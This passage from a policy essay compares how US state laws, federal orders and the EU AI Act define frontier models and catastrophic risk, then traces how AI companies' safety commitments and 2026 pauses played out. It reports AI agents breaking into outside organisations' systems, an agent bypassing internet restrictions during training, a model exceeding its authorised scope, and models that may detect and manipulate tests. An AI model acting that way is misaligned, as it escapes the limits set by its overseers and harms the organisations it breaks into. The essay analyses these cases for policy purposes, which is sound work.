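| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Frontier model | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | 1 January 2027 |
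| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier model | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Covered frontier model | None in the order | None | Dangerous cyber capabilities | June 2026; voluntary |

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) based its definition on danger. A "dual-use foundation model" had at least tens of billions of parameters and performed very well at tasks that seriously threatened security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. Examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards. Because it would have been hard to tell in advance whether a model met the definition, the duty to report to the government began at 10²⁶ FLOP until the Commerce Department set better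 technical conditions. CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records that President Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office.

The first of the EU's two categories is the general-purpose AI model, which "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, according to *Article 51* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at 10²³ FLOP for models that generate language, which most capable commercial language models exceed, according to the compliance site Tech Jacks Solutions. Developers of all these models have documentation and copyright duties.

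Heavier duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to DATUREX's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, a model enters this category if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the category is for the most advanced models of the day and any others with an equivalent impact. The definition therefore depends mainly on how a model compares with others, as did the one the British government chose for its 2023 summit. Changes to the Act in July 2026 left both criteria in place, according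 to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that passed 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Jackson (2025) reported in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* that his main objection was that the bill targeted large models regardless of their risk, even though small ones could also be dangerous. A group of experts he asked for advice agreed in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that lawmakers should also consider evaluations of a model's risk and how widely people use it.

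Three months later Newsom signed SB 53, which identifies models by the same threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. One likely reason for keeping this threshold is that SB 53 requires less of developers, mainly that they publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, so including a harmless model by mistake does less damage.

Legislators also narrowed SB 53 by adding a revenue test. In July 2025 a committee analysis for the California Assembly proposed a threshold of $100 million a year, to avoid overburdening small startups. The final bill raised it to $500 million. A later Assembly analysis lists this among several changes that answered opponents' concerns. Another of those changes removed models below the compute threshold from the bill.

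Under SB 53's revenue test, a startup that raised several billion dollars and trained the most capable model in the world, but had nothing to sell yet, would be a "frontier developer" but not a "large frontier developer". It would avoid the heaviest duties until the year after its revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, passed $500 million. The cost test in SB 1047 would have covered it immediately.

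New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, had its own definition of the models it covered, which combined 10²⁶ FLOP with a training cost of $100 million. It also covered knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large model's output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Hochul had already negotiated amendments with lawmakers, and she signed them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version uses California's definition of covered models. Illinois adopted the same thresholds in July 2026 and added yearly audits by independent firms.

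In June 2026, the federal government returned to defining frontier models by the danger they pose, but only in cybersecurity. Under Executive Order 14409, classified tests determine whether a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A model that was excellent at biology but poor at hacking would not qualify. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, leaves the threshold to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). Developers can't determine for themselves whether a model meets this threshold, although they can do so with a compute threshold. They can volunteer to have the government check a model they are still building.

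### Working out a model's legal status

Researchers commonly estimate training compute from two figures, the number of parameters in a model and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

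The two models in this table have the sizes Meta reported for its Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B, both released in 2024.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Estimated training compute | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Compared with the EU's 10²⁵ | 63% | 380% |
| Compared with the states' 10²⁶ | 6% | 38% |
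| Status in the EU | General-purpose AI model | General-purpose AI model, presumed to have systemic risk |
| Status in California, New York and Illinois | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model |

European regulators presume that Meta's larger model is among the most advanced in the world, but California law doesn't classify it as a frontier model. Meta would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

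Under the 2025 guidelines, the developer can challenge the model's European status by rebutting the presumption, which requires showing that the model's capabilities don't present a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Much stronger models were available by late 2026, which would have helped such a case. In California a developer has no comparable way to argue that a model above the threshold is harmless.

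The calculation is more complicated for models that use only some of their parameters at a time. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token, and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the active parameters gives the better estimate, because the EU's threshold applies to operations the computers performed. That estimate is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold, while using all the parameters would give about 6 × 10²⁵, well above it.

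The laws also differ in which computation they count. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The EU Act's explanatory recitals also include the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which SB 53 doesn't mention. If a developer uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to generate practice problems with an older model and 9 × 10²⁵ to train a new model on them, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, but it falls below California's threshold if generating the problems isn't counted. Lawfare lists "frontier model" among the key ambiguities in California's AI laws and warns that if officials don't resolve them, companies may face years of uncertainty while the courts do.

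### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers wanted to regulate capable models, and training compute is related to capability. Lawfare traces the 10²⁶ threshold to "scaling laws", the finding that models trained with more compute tend to perform better. This is true on average, so a particular model trained with more compute isn't necessarily more capable than one trained with less.

Compute also has practical advantages over testing a model directly. Anderljung and colleagues had noted that developers can estimate it before training. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the drafters of the EU Act relied on this, since training a large model takes considerable planning. Capability tests can only come later, and their results depend on how hard the testers work to draw out the model's abilities.

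A high threshold also keeps the number of regulated companies small. Only a handful of models had passed 10²⁶ FLOP by mid-2026, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. A university laboratory or a small software company can be confident that it is exempt without hiring a lawyer. MultiState's account of New York's negotiations suggests that lawmakers valued this simplicity, since they replaced their own combination of tests with California's.

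### How the measure fails

Better training methods are the most obvious problem for compute thresholds. DeepSeek said V3 performed about as well as leading closed models, though its estimated compute was a third of the EU's threshold. The Commission could still have designated such a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact justified this. Officials in California, New York and Illinois have no similar power over a model below 10²⁶ FLOP.

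A second company can also change a model after its developer has finished training it. Under SB 53, a "frontier developer" must have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold (definition quoted in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). A company that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it for hacking might need less than a thousandth of that compute, so it would probably not count as a frontier developer.

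SB 1047 would have covered some fine-tuning by other companies if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The EU's guidelines count a company that modifies a general-purpose model as a developer in its own right if the change uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the larger model in the table, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Someone can make a model much more dangerous with far less compute, for instance by training it to ignore its safeguards.

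Distillation creates a similar gap, because a small model trained on answers from a model above 10²⁶ FLOP could itself stay far below the threshold. New York's original law covered such models, but California's definition, which New York later adopted, does not mention distillation. In the EU, smaller variants of a general-purpose model also count as general-purpose models, according to Technology's Legal Edge.

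Computation used to run a model doesn't count towards any of these thresholds. A model with 70 billion parameters performs roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 1,000 tokens. If it writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, it uses a hundred times as much computation and may solve problems it would otherwise get wrong. Users can also run many copies of a model together or connect it to other software. In each case the model's training compute stays the same, so its legal status does too.

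A company's newest model can use less training compute than the one it replaces. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model, because the company had concentrated on the later stages of training. OpenAI did not publish the figures. If the estimate is right, a regulator ranking the two models by compute would have ranked the less capable one higher.

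A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Analysts cited by Mondaq expect about 30 models to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of these will presumably be less capable than the most advanced models of their time, but they will still be "frontier models" in three states. In October 2026 David Sacks, a technology investor who had advised President Trump on AI, criticised a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which he said Anthropic had written. He asked whether that was "still the frontier" and predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

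Sacks's complaint is reasonable if "frontier" means the leading edge, but weaker if it means dangerous. California's legislators acknowledged that the two can differ. Their findings in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may later pose catastrophic risks that require further legislation.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The harm thresholds in the state laws determine which risks a developer has to assess and manage once a model has passed the compute threshold. They don't affect which models the laws cover.

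In SB 53, "catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, as the National Law Review notes. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
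- carried out a cyberattack, or acted in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definition as virtually identical to California's and New York's.

The EU Act defines "systemic risk" much more broadly, as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, could significantly affect the European market, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and can spread at scale. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

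These examples show how far apart the two ideas are:

| What happens | Catastrophic risk under SB 53? | Systemic risk under the EU Act? |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps someone make a nerve agent that kills 60 people | Yes | Probably |
| A model helps with ten separate attacks that each kill 10 people | No, unless a court treats them as one incident | Probably |
| Employers across Europe use a leading model that rejects qualified applicants because of their race | No | Possibly, as a threat to fundamental rights |
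| A model's advice makes thousands of users' mental illness worse | No | Possibly, as a threat to public health |

California therefore took the narrow side of the dispute over which harms "AI safety" covers, and the EU came closer to the broad side, though neither settled the dispute for everyone. California has other laws on discrimination and children's use of chatbots, so its legislators may simply have wanted to address different harms separately.

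SB 53 also defines the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report to the state. The definition doesn't clearly cover attacks like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), and neither was reported. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round safety controls, so OpenAI might have had to report the attack on that ground.

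Newsom ordered a review on 18 September. One of the proposals would change the definition to include loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

### Who can change the thresholds

The European Commission has the most direct power to keep its definition up to date. It can change the compute threshold through a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It can also add other measures, such as benchmark scores, as algorithms and hardware improve. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, it can designate an individual model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists.

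California's legislators considered a similar power. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have had a state agency update the definition of "covered model" every year from January 2027, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. If the agency missed the first deadline, the original definition would have stayed in force, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered, but legislators removed that provision.

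Under the final version of SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change the law. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department must consider, among other things, thresholds in federal law and international standards, and the views of academics, companies and open-source developers (Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the list). Elected legislators keep control over who has to follow the law, but each new threshold needs a new statute, which is a slow process for a technology that changes within months.

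Illinois also relies on an annual report that recommends updates. Its emergency management agency must identify federal rules at least as strict as the state's, so that developers who follow them can satisfy the matching state requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York gave rulemaking power to a new office in its Department of Financial Services (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). In the federal system, the NSA's director sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" after consulting other officials, and needs no vote or public debate to do so.

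### Whether this is closure

"Frontier model" now has a settled legal meaning in three American states, which use the same compute threshold, revenue test and harm threshold. Any developer with users in one of these states has to follow its rules. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and called the three laws the beginning of "a de facto national framework", according to Mondaq. In Pinch and Bijker's terms, this is closure, at least among those states' lawmakers and the companies they regulate.

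Elsewhere the definition is not settled. A Michigan bill would use spending instead of compute, covering companies that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on any one model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. The draft bill that Sacks attacked uses a tenth of the states' threshold, and the NSA is supposed to judge models by their hacking ability. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that laws and voluntary commitments on advanced AI increasingly call for similar practices from developers but differ on which models and companies they cover. Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (November 2026) still treated the choice of companies to cover under laws like SB 53 as an open design question.

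The three states have agreed more on a casualty threshold than on the danger they are regulating. New York's original law set its harm threshold at 100 people dead or seriously injured. By the following March, the state had lowered it to 50, the same as California's. Hochul wanted "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Matching California made the law easier for companies to follow, but it is not evidence that New York's lawmakers had changed their minds about how many casualties make a catastrophe.

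A compute threshold lets people with different beliefs support the same law. Someone who fears extinction can regard 10²⁶ FLOP as an early warning, a startup founder as a guarantee that the law will not cover their company, and an official as something a small office can check. Grinnell's instructions to his collectors similarly let people with different aims work together.

Agreeing to measure compute is different from agreeing on a danger, and the difference matters when a model's training compute doesn't reflect how dangerous it is. Suppose a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. It is above the EU threshold, and if better methods reduced the compute needed to 5 × 10²⁴, the Commission could still designate it. California's law would apply in neither case. Now suppose a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP proves to be harmless. Its developer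 can contest its status in the EU, but it remains a frontier model in California. European officials can consider how dangerous a model is, while Californian officials must rely on the compute threshold until the legislature changes it. The drawback of the European approach is that developers can be less certain of their status, and regulators have to make judgements that companies may challenge.

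Legislators have mostly avoided defining "safety" and "alignment". SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" without defining safety, and the Illinois law has "Safety" in its title, but its provisions rely on the term "catastrophic risk". The EU AI Act defines a "safety component" of a product, but not safety itself. One of its recitals mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase as ambiguous as the similar one in the Bletchley Declaration. Recitals help courts interpret an act but impose no duties of their own.

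None of the three state laws requires a developer to show that its model is aligned. SB 53 instead names one thing a misaligned model might do, which is to deceive its developer to escape control. Officials can investigate such deception without deciding whether alignment means good values, good intentions or obedience. Such investigations would reveal less about a model that has bad aims but has not yet acted on them.

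That may become harder if California adopts the proposals its government published on 16 November 2026. Officials could order a developer to halt a model if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Any loss of control would have to be reported, even if nobody was hurt, so "loss of control" would need a definition that does not depend on harm. An agent that ignores one instruction has escaped control in a trivial sense, and if every such case were reported, the state would struggle to find the serious ones.

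Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reported that the state could also limit the use of AI to design AI. None of this was law as of 7 December, when legislators were due to return. A law they pass in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin supports the limit but points out that it needs a definition of "AI research" that companies can't avoid by renaming the work.

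## Company commitments and how their wording held up, 2023 to 2026

California's proposals would let officials order a developer to halt a dangerous model. Developers in the United States have mostly made that decision themselves, and since 2023 they have published promises about when they would stop. In 2026, after AI agents broke into the computers of outside organisations, the companies had to decide what words like "pause" and "alignment" required of them.

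### What 16 companies promised in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, as well as Zhipu.ai from China, a country that did not sign the governments' own declaration. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

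Each company would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". "In the extreme", a company that could not keep the risks below those thresholds would agree "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

This sounds strict, but the company makes nearly every decision that leads up to it:

1. It decides which risks are severe.
2. It sets the threshold, with input from "trusted actors" that include its home government "as appropriate".
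3. It judges whether its safeguards bring the remaining risk below the threshold.
4. It judges whether better safeguards are impossible or merely late.

Two companies could keep their commitments and still respond differently to the same test result. If tests showed that a model raised a biology graduate's chance of making a dangerous virus from 1% to 3%, a company that had set its threshold at a doubling of the chance would have to add safeguards or stop, while one that had set it at an overall chance of 10% could release the model.

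The commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the companies defined by rank, so a dangerous model drops out once rivals overtake it.

In the Seoul commitments, the companies agreed to explain how they chose their thresholds, to give examples of intolerable situations, and to make it possible to check whether a model had crossed a threshold. A loose shared text would then lead each company to write a precise one, much like the structure that Star and Griesemer found at the museum. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's commentary for the research organisation GovAI, reports that 12 companies had published frameworks by early 2026. The Seoul commitments did not prompt all of these, because Anthropic published its framework eight months before the commitments were made.

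### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required the company to have a matching set of safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as helping people make biological weapons. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It specified ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more.

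The promise to pause followed from this scheme. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's scaling outpaced its ability to follow its safety procedures. Williams and Freund quote a stronger statement, in which Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

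A footnote contained an exception, which Anthropic widened in the second version and made central to the third.

| Version | When Anthropic would hold back a model | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | It lacked the safeguards its policy required | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | It lacked adequate safeguards | A competitor had passed a threshold, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards |
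| 3.0, February 2026 | It had a clear lead, or all its leading competitors had strong safeguards | Not needed, because the promise now depends on competitors from the start |

The exception in version 2.0 already covered an ordinary commercial race, so from October 2024 Anthropic was promising to pause unless a rival was going ahead with weaker protections.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* version 3.0 (2026) sets two conditions for delay, both narrower than the table can show. Both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic provisionally defines as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If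 it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good.

Neither scenario applies if Anthropic is level with two rivals and one of them has weak safeguards. Anthropic has not promised to delay in a close race like this, which is the situation that worries many people most.

Version 3.0 also turned Anthropic's own commitment to protect future models against theft by the most capable states into a recommendation for the whole industry. It removed the lower of two thresholds for automated AI research, the point at which a model could do all the work of a junior remote researcher. Anthropic promised to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors did. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals, which it said were not "hard commitments", and a report on its models' risks every three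 to six months.

### The defence and the critics

Anthropic's main argument in the policy is that one careful company can't keep the world safe by pausing while others continue, because then "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Some of the strictest safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve, and the US government had turned against regulation.

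Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher ASLs to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. The undefined terms had left Anthropic enough discretion to keep its promise to pause while making sure it never had to pause.

Williams and Freund describe a related problem. The threshold was vague, and the company had to judge whether a model had crossed it. Declaring that it had would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to.

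The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered AI companies' safety promises worthless. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first. They argue that a real pause would have been a sacrifice that showed the company took the danger seriously, and might have pushed governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model anyway would not have the same effect. But they had never thought a pause likely, and they eventually concluded that an honest account of the constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep.

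The defence is more convincing about what Anthropic should do now than about what it let people believe earlier. Williams and Freund write that many people took the promise as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Anthropic gained trust from that reading, while the footnote committed it only to something weaker. This had the same effect as strategic polysemy, though nothing shows that Anthropic planned it.

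Anthropic's new wording leaves just as much to judgement. Many of its recommendations for the industry call for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, but Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good one and would prefer outside bodies to judge. For its own decisions, it uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning, giving existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. It deals with the different definition in California's SB 53 in a separate document.

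By the end of May 2026 Anthropic had published three more versions of the policy.

### What "pace" asks for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described this as a request for tools to use if a slowdown ever became necessary.

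Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wanted to slow down at once. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for this because AI had begun to speed up AI development, and because he thought a more capable swarm with the same faults as OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his proposal, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

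He proposed three steps:

1. Evaluators from outside organisations work inside each company, with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes a slowdown verifiable but does not impose one. The second step limits speed, but Amodei gave no figure for the limits. "Unchecked" is also ambiguous, because a company could say that its evaluators had checked its progress and that the limit did not apply.

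Other executives responded with ideas of their own about what should slow down.

| Who | What would slow down | When |
|---|---|---|
| July letter | Automated AI development | If it becomes necessary |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI development in general, so that society can adapt | Perhaps (July); agreed that it was needed (September) |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Improvement in what models can do | Now |
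| Elon Musk, xAI | Public release, while research goes on | When a company chooses |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Particular releases | When a company finds a problem |

Altman had said on a podcast in July that it might be necessary to pace AI development to give society enough time "to harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This purpose differs from Amodei's, because a society can harden its computer networks without anyone learning to align a model. After the essay appeared, Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and he promised that OpenAI would also take in evaluators.

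Musk also endorsed the essay. But he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first worry, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and said Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

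The companies may have had a legal reason to stay vague, since a shared figure for the speed limit would be easier to sue over as well as easier to enforce. Competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law, and Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging". Plaintiffs had already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI by the time the law firm Crowell & Moring analysed the matter in October in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

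In November Amodei redirected the request to legislators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) listed five principles for a law, including "speed limits" on AI that improves itself and, separately, pacing the frontier. "Pacing" now referred to both the whole plan and one part of it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi still opened by asking what pacing meant and which concrete steps it required.

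### The pauses of 2026

While the executives discussed pacing, their companies stopped some of their work. Axios reported that Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

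Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. It halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI's next pause was much wider. In September an agent in a training run bypassed restrictions on its internet access. The company announced that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). "Inference" means running a model, so the pause affected use as well as training.

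A "pause" could thus mean anything from a break in one kind of training to a stop on most work with the best models. These pauses followed incidents, whereas Anthropic's 2023 promise called for a pause when a model outgrew safeguards the company had specified in advance.

Anthropic's pause came about six months after it dropped the promise, so the written policy was a poor guide to what the company would do. The pause doesn't refute Anthropic's argument about competition, because losing some training environments for a few weeks was a much smaller setback than the open-ended halt the old policy might have required, and its main rival was pausing at about the same time. In November Amodei called "stopping or pausing AI development" infeasible and undesirable, referring to AI development as a whole.

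### Alignment as a condition for release

OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In September it shelved the planned October release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card, a document on the model's abilities and safety, that put the risk from misalignment at "low".

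These judgements are hard to compare because OpenAI tested whether the model kept to its limits, while a risk rating also depends on how much damage the model could do and how closely people watch it. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic said the argument that a model posed little risk of sabotage could at first "rely heavily on capability limitations". As models improved, the argument would need other support, such as monitoring and evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive. Anthropic had revised the policy by September, so the criteria for Opus 5.5 may have differed in detail.

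A model that exceeds its instructions once in 200 tasks would fail a strict test of staying within scope, but the risk could still be low if it worked only in a sealed system where people reviewed every action. A model could also pass by recognising the tests, and Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

Christiano defined alignment by what a model is trying to do, and neither result establishes that. Staying within scope is closer to obedience, and a model can pose a low risk because it is weak or well supervised. Both are sensible requirements for release, but a reader who knows only that one model failed on "alignment" and another passed can't tell which is better aligned.

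### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document is one page long, and its wording appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

| What each company agreed to do | What the wording leaves open |
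|---|---|
| Monitor its models' "capabilities and alignment", and ensure they do not hack or access systems "in unintended ways" | What alignment is, and whose intentions count |
| Empower an internal team to check that the controls operate "as intended" | What the controls have to achieve |
| Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator | Who counts as independent, and how much they may see |
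| Have an independent committee of the board oversee all this | What happens if the committee and the management disagree |

An auditor who checks only whether controls operate "as intended" could approve weak controls that work as the company designed them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also names no common auditor or testing method. Anthropic's policy is more exact about who can serve as an outside reviewer. It bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company and teams whose income depends entirely on Anthropic and similar firms.

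Nobody can enforce the accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". On legislation, the signatories wrote only that "it may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology evolves. In November, IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026) relayed criticism that Washington increasingly depended on private firms to assess and control powerful AI.

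The accord contains no limit on speed, which helps explain who signed it. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Trump had rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Zuckerberg, who saw no need for a general slowdown, called the companies' commitment to controls and audits "a significant positive step". Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. But he had asked for continuous access, and a company could satisfy the accord by hiring an auditor for occasional visits.

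Officials and the companies met on 3 December to discuss how to carry out the accord and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for its controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same day. These dates are the first part of the accord that an outsider could easily check.

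The December statement was also slightly more specific about "alignment", which companies would monitor so that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways". The September text used "unintended" instead of "unexpected". The change may be accidental, but the words cover different cases. After the summer of 2026, a developer might well expect its agents to try to break out of a test, even though it did not intend them to.

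## Researchers sort the meanings of "alignment", 2022 to 2026

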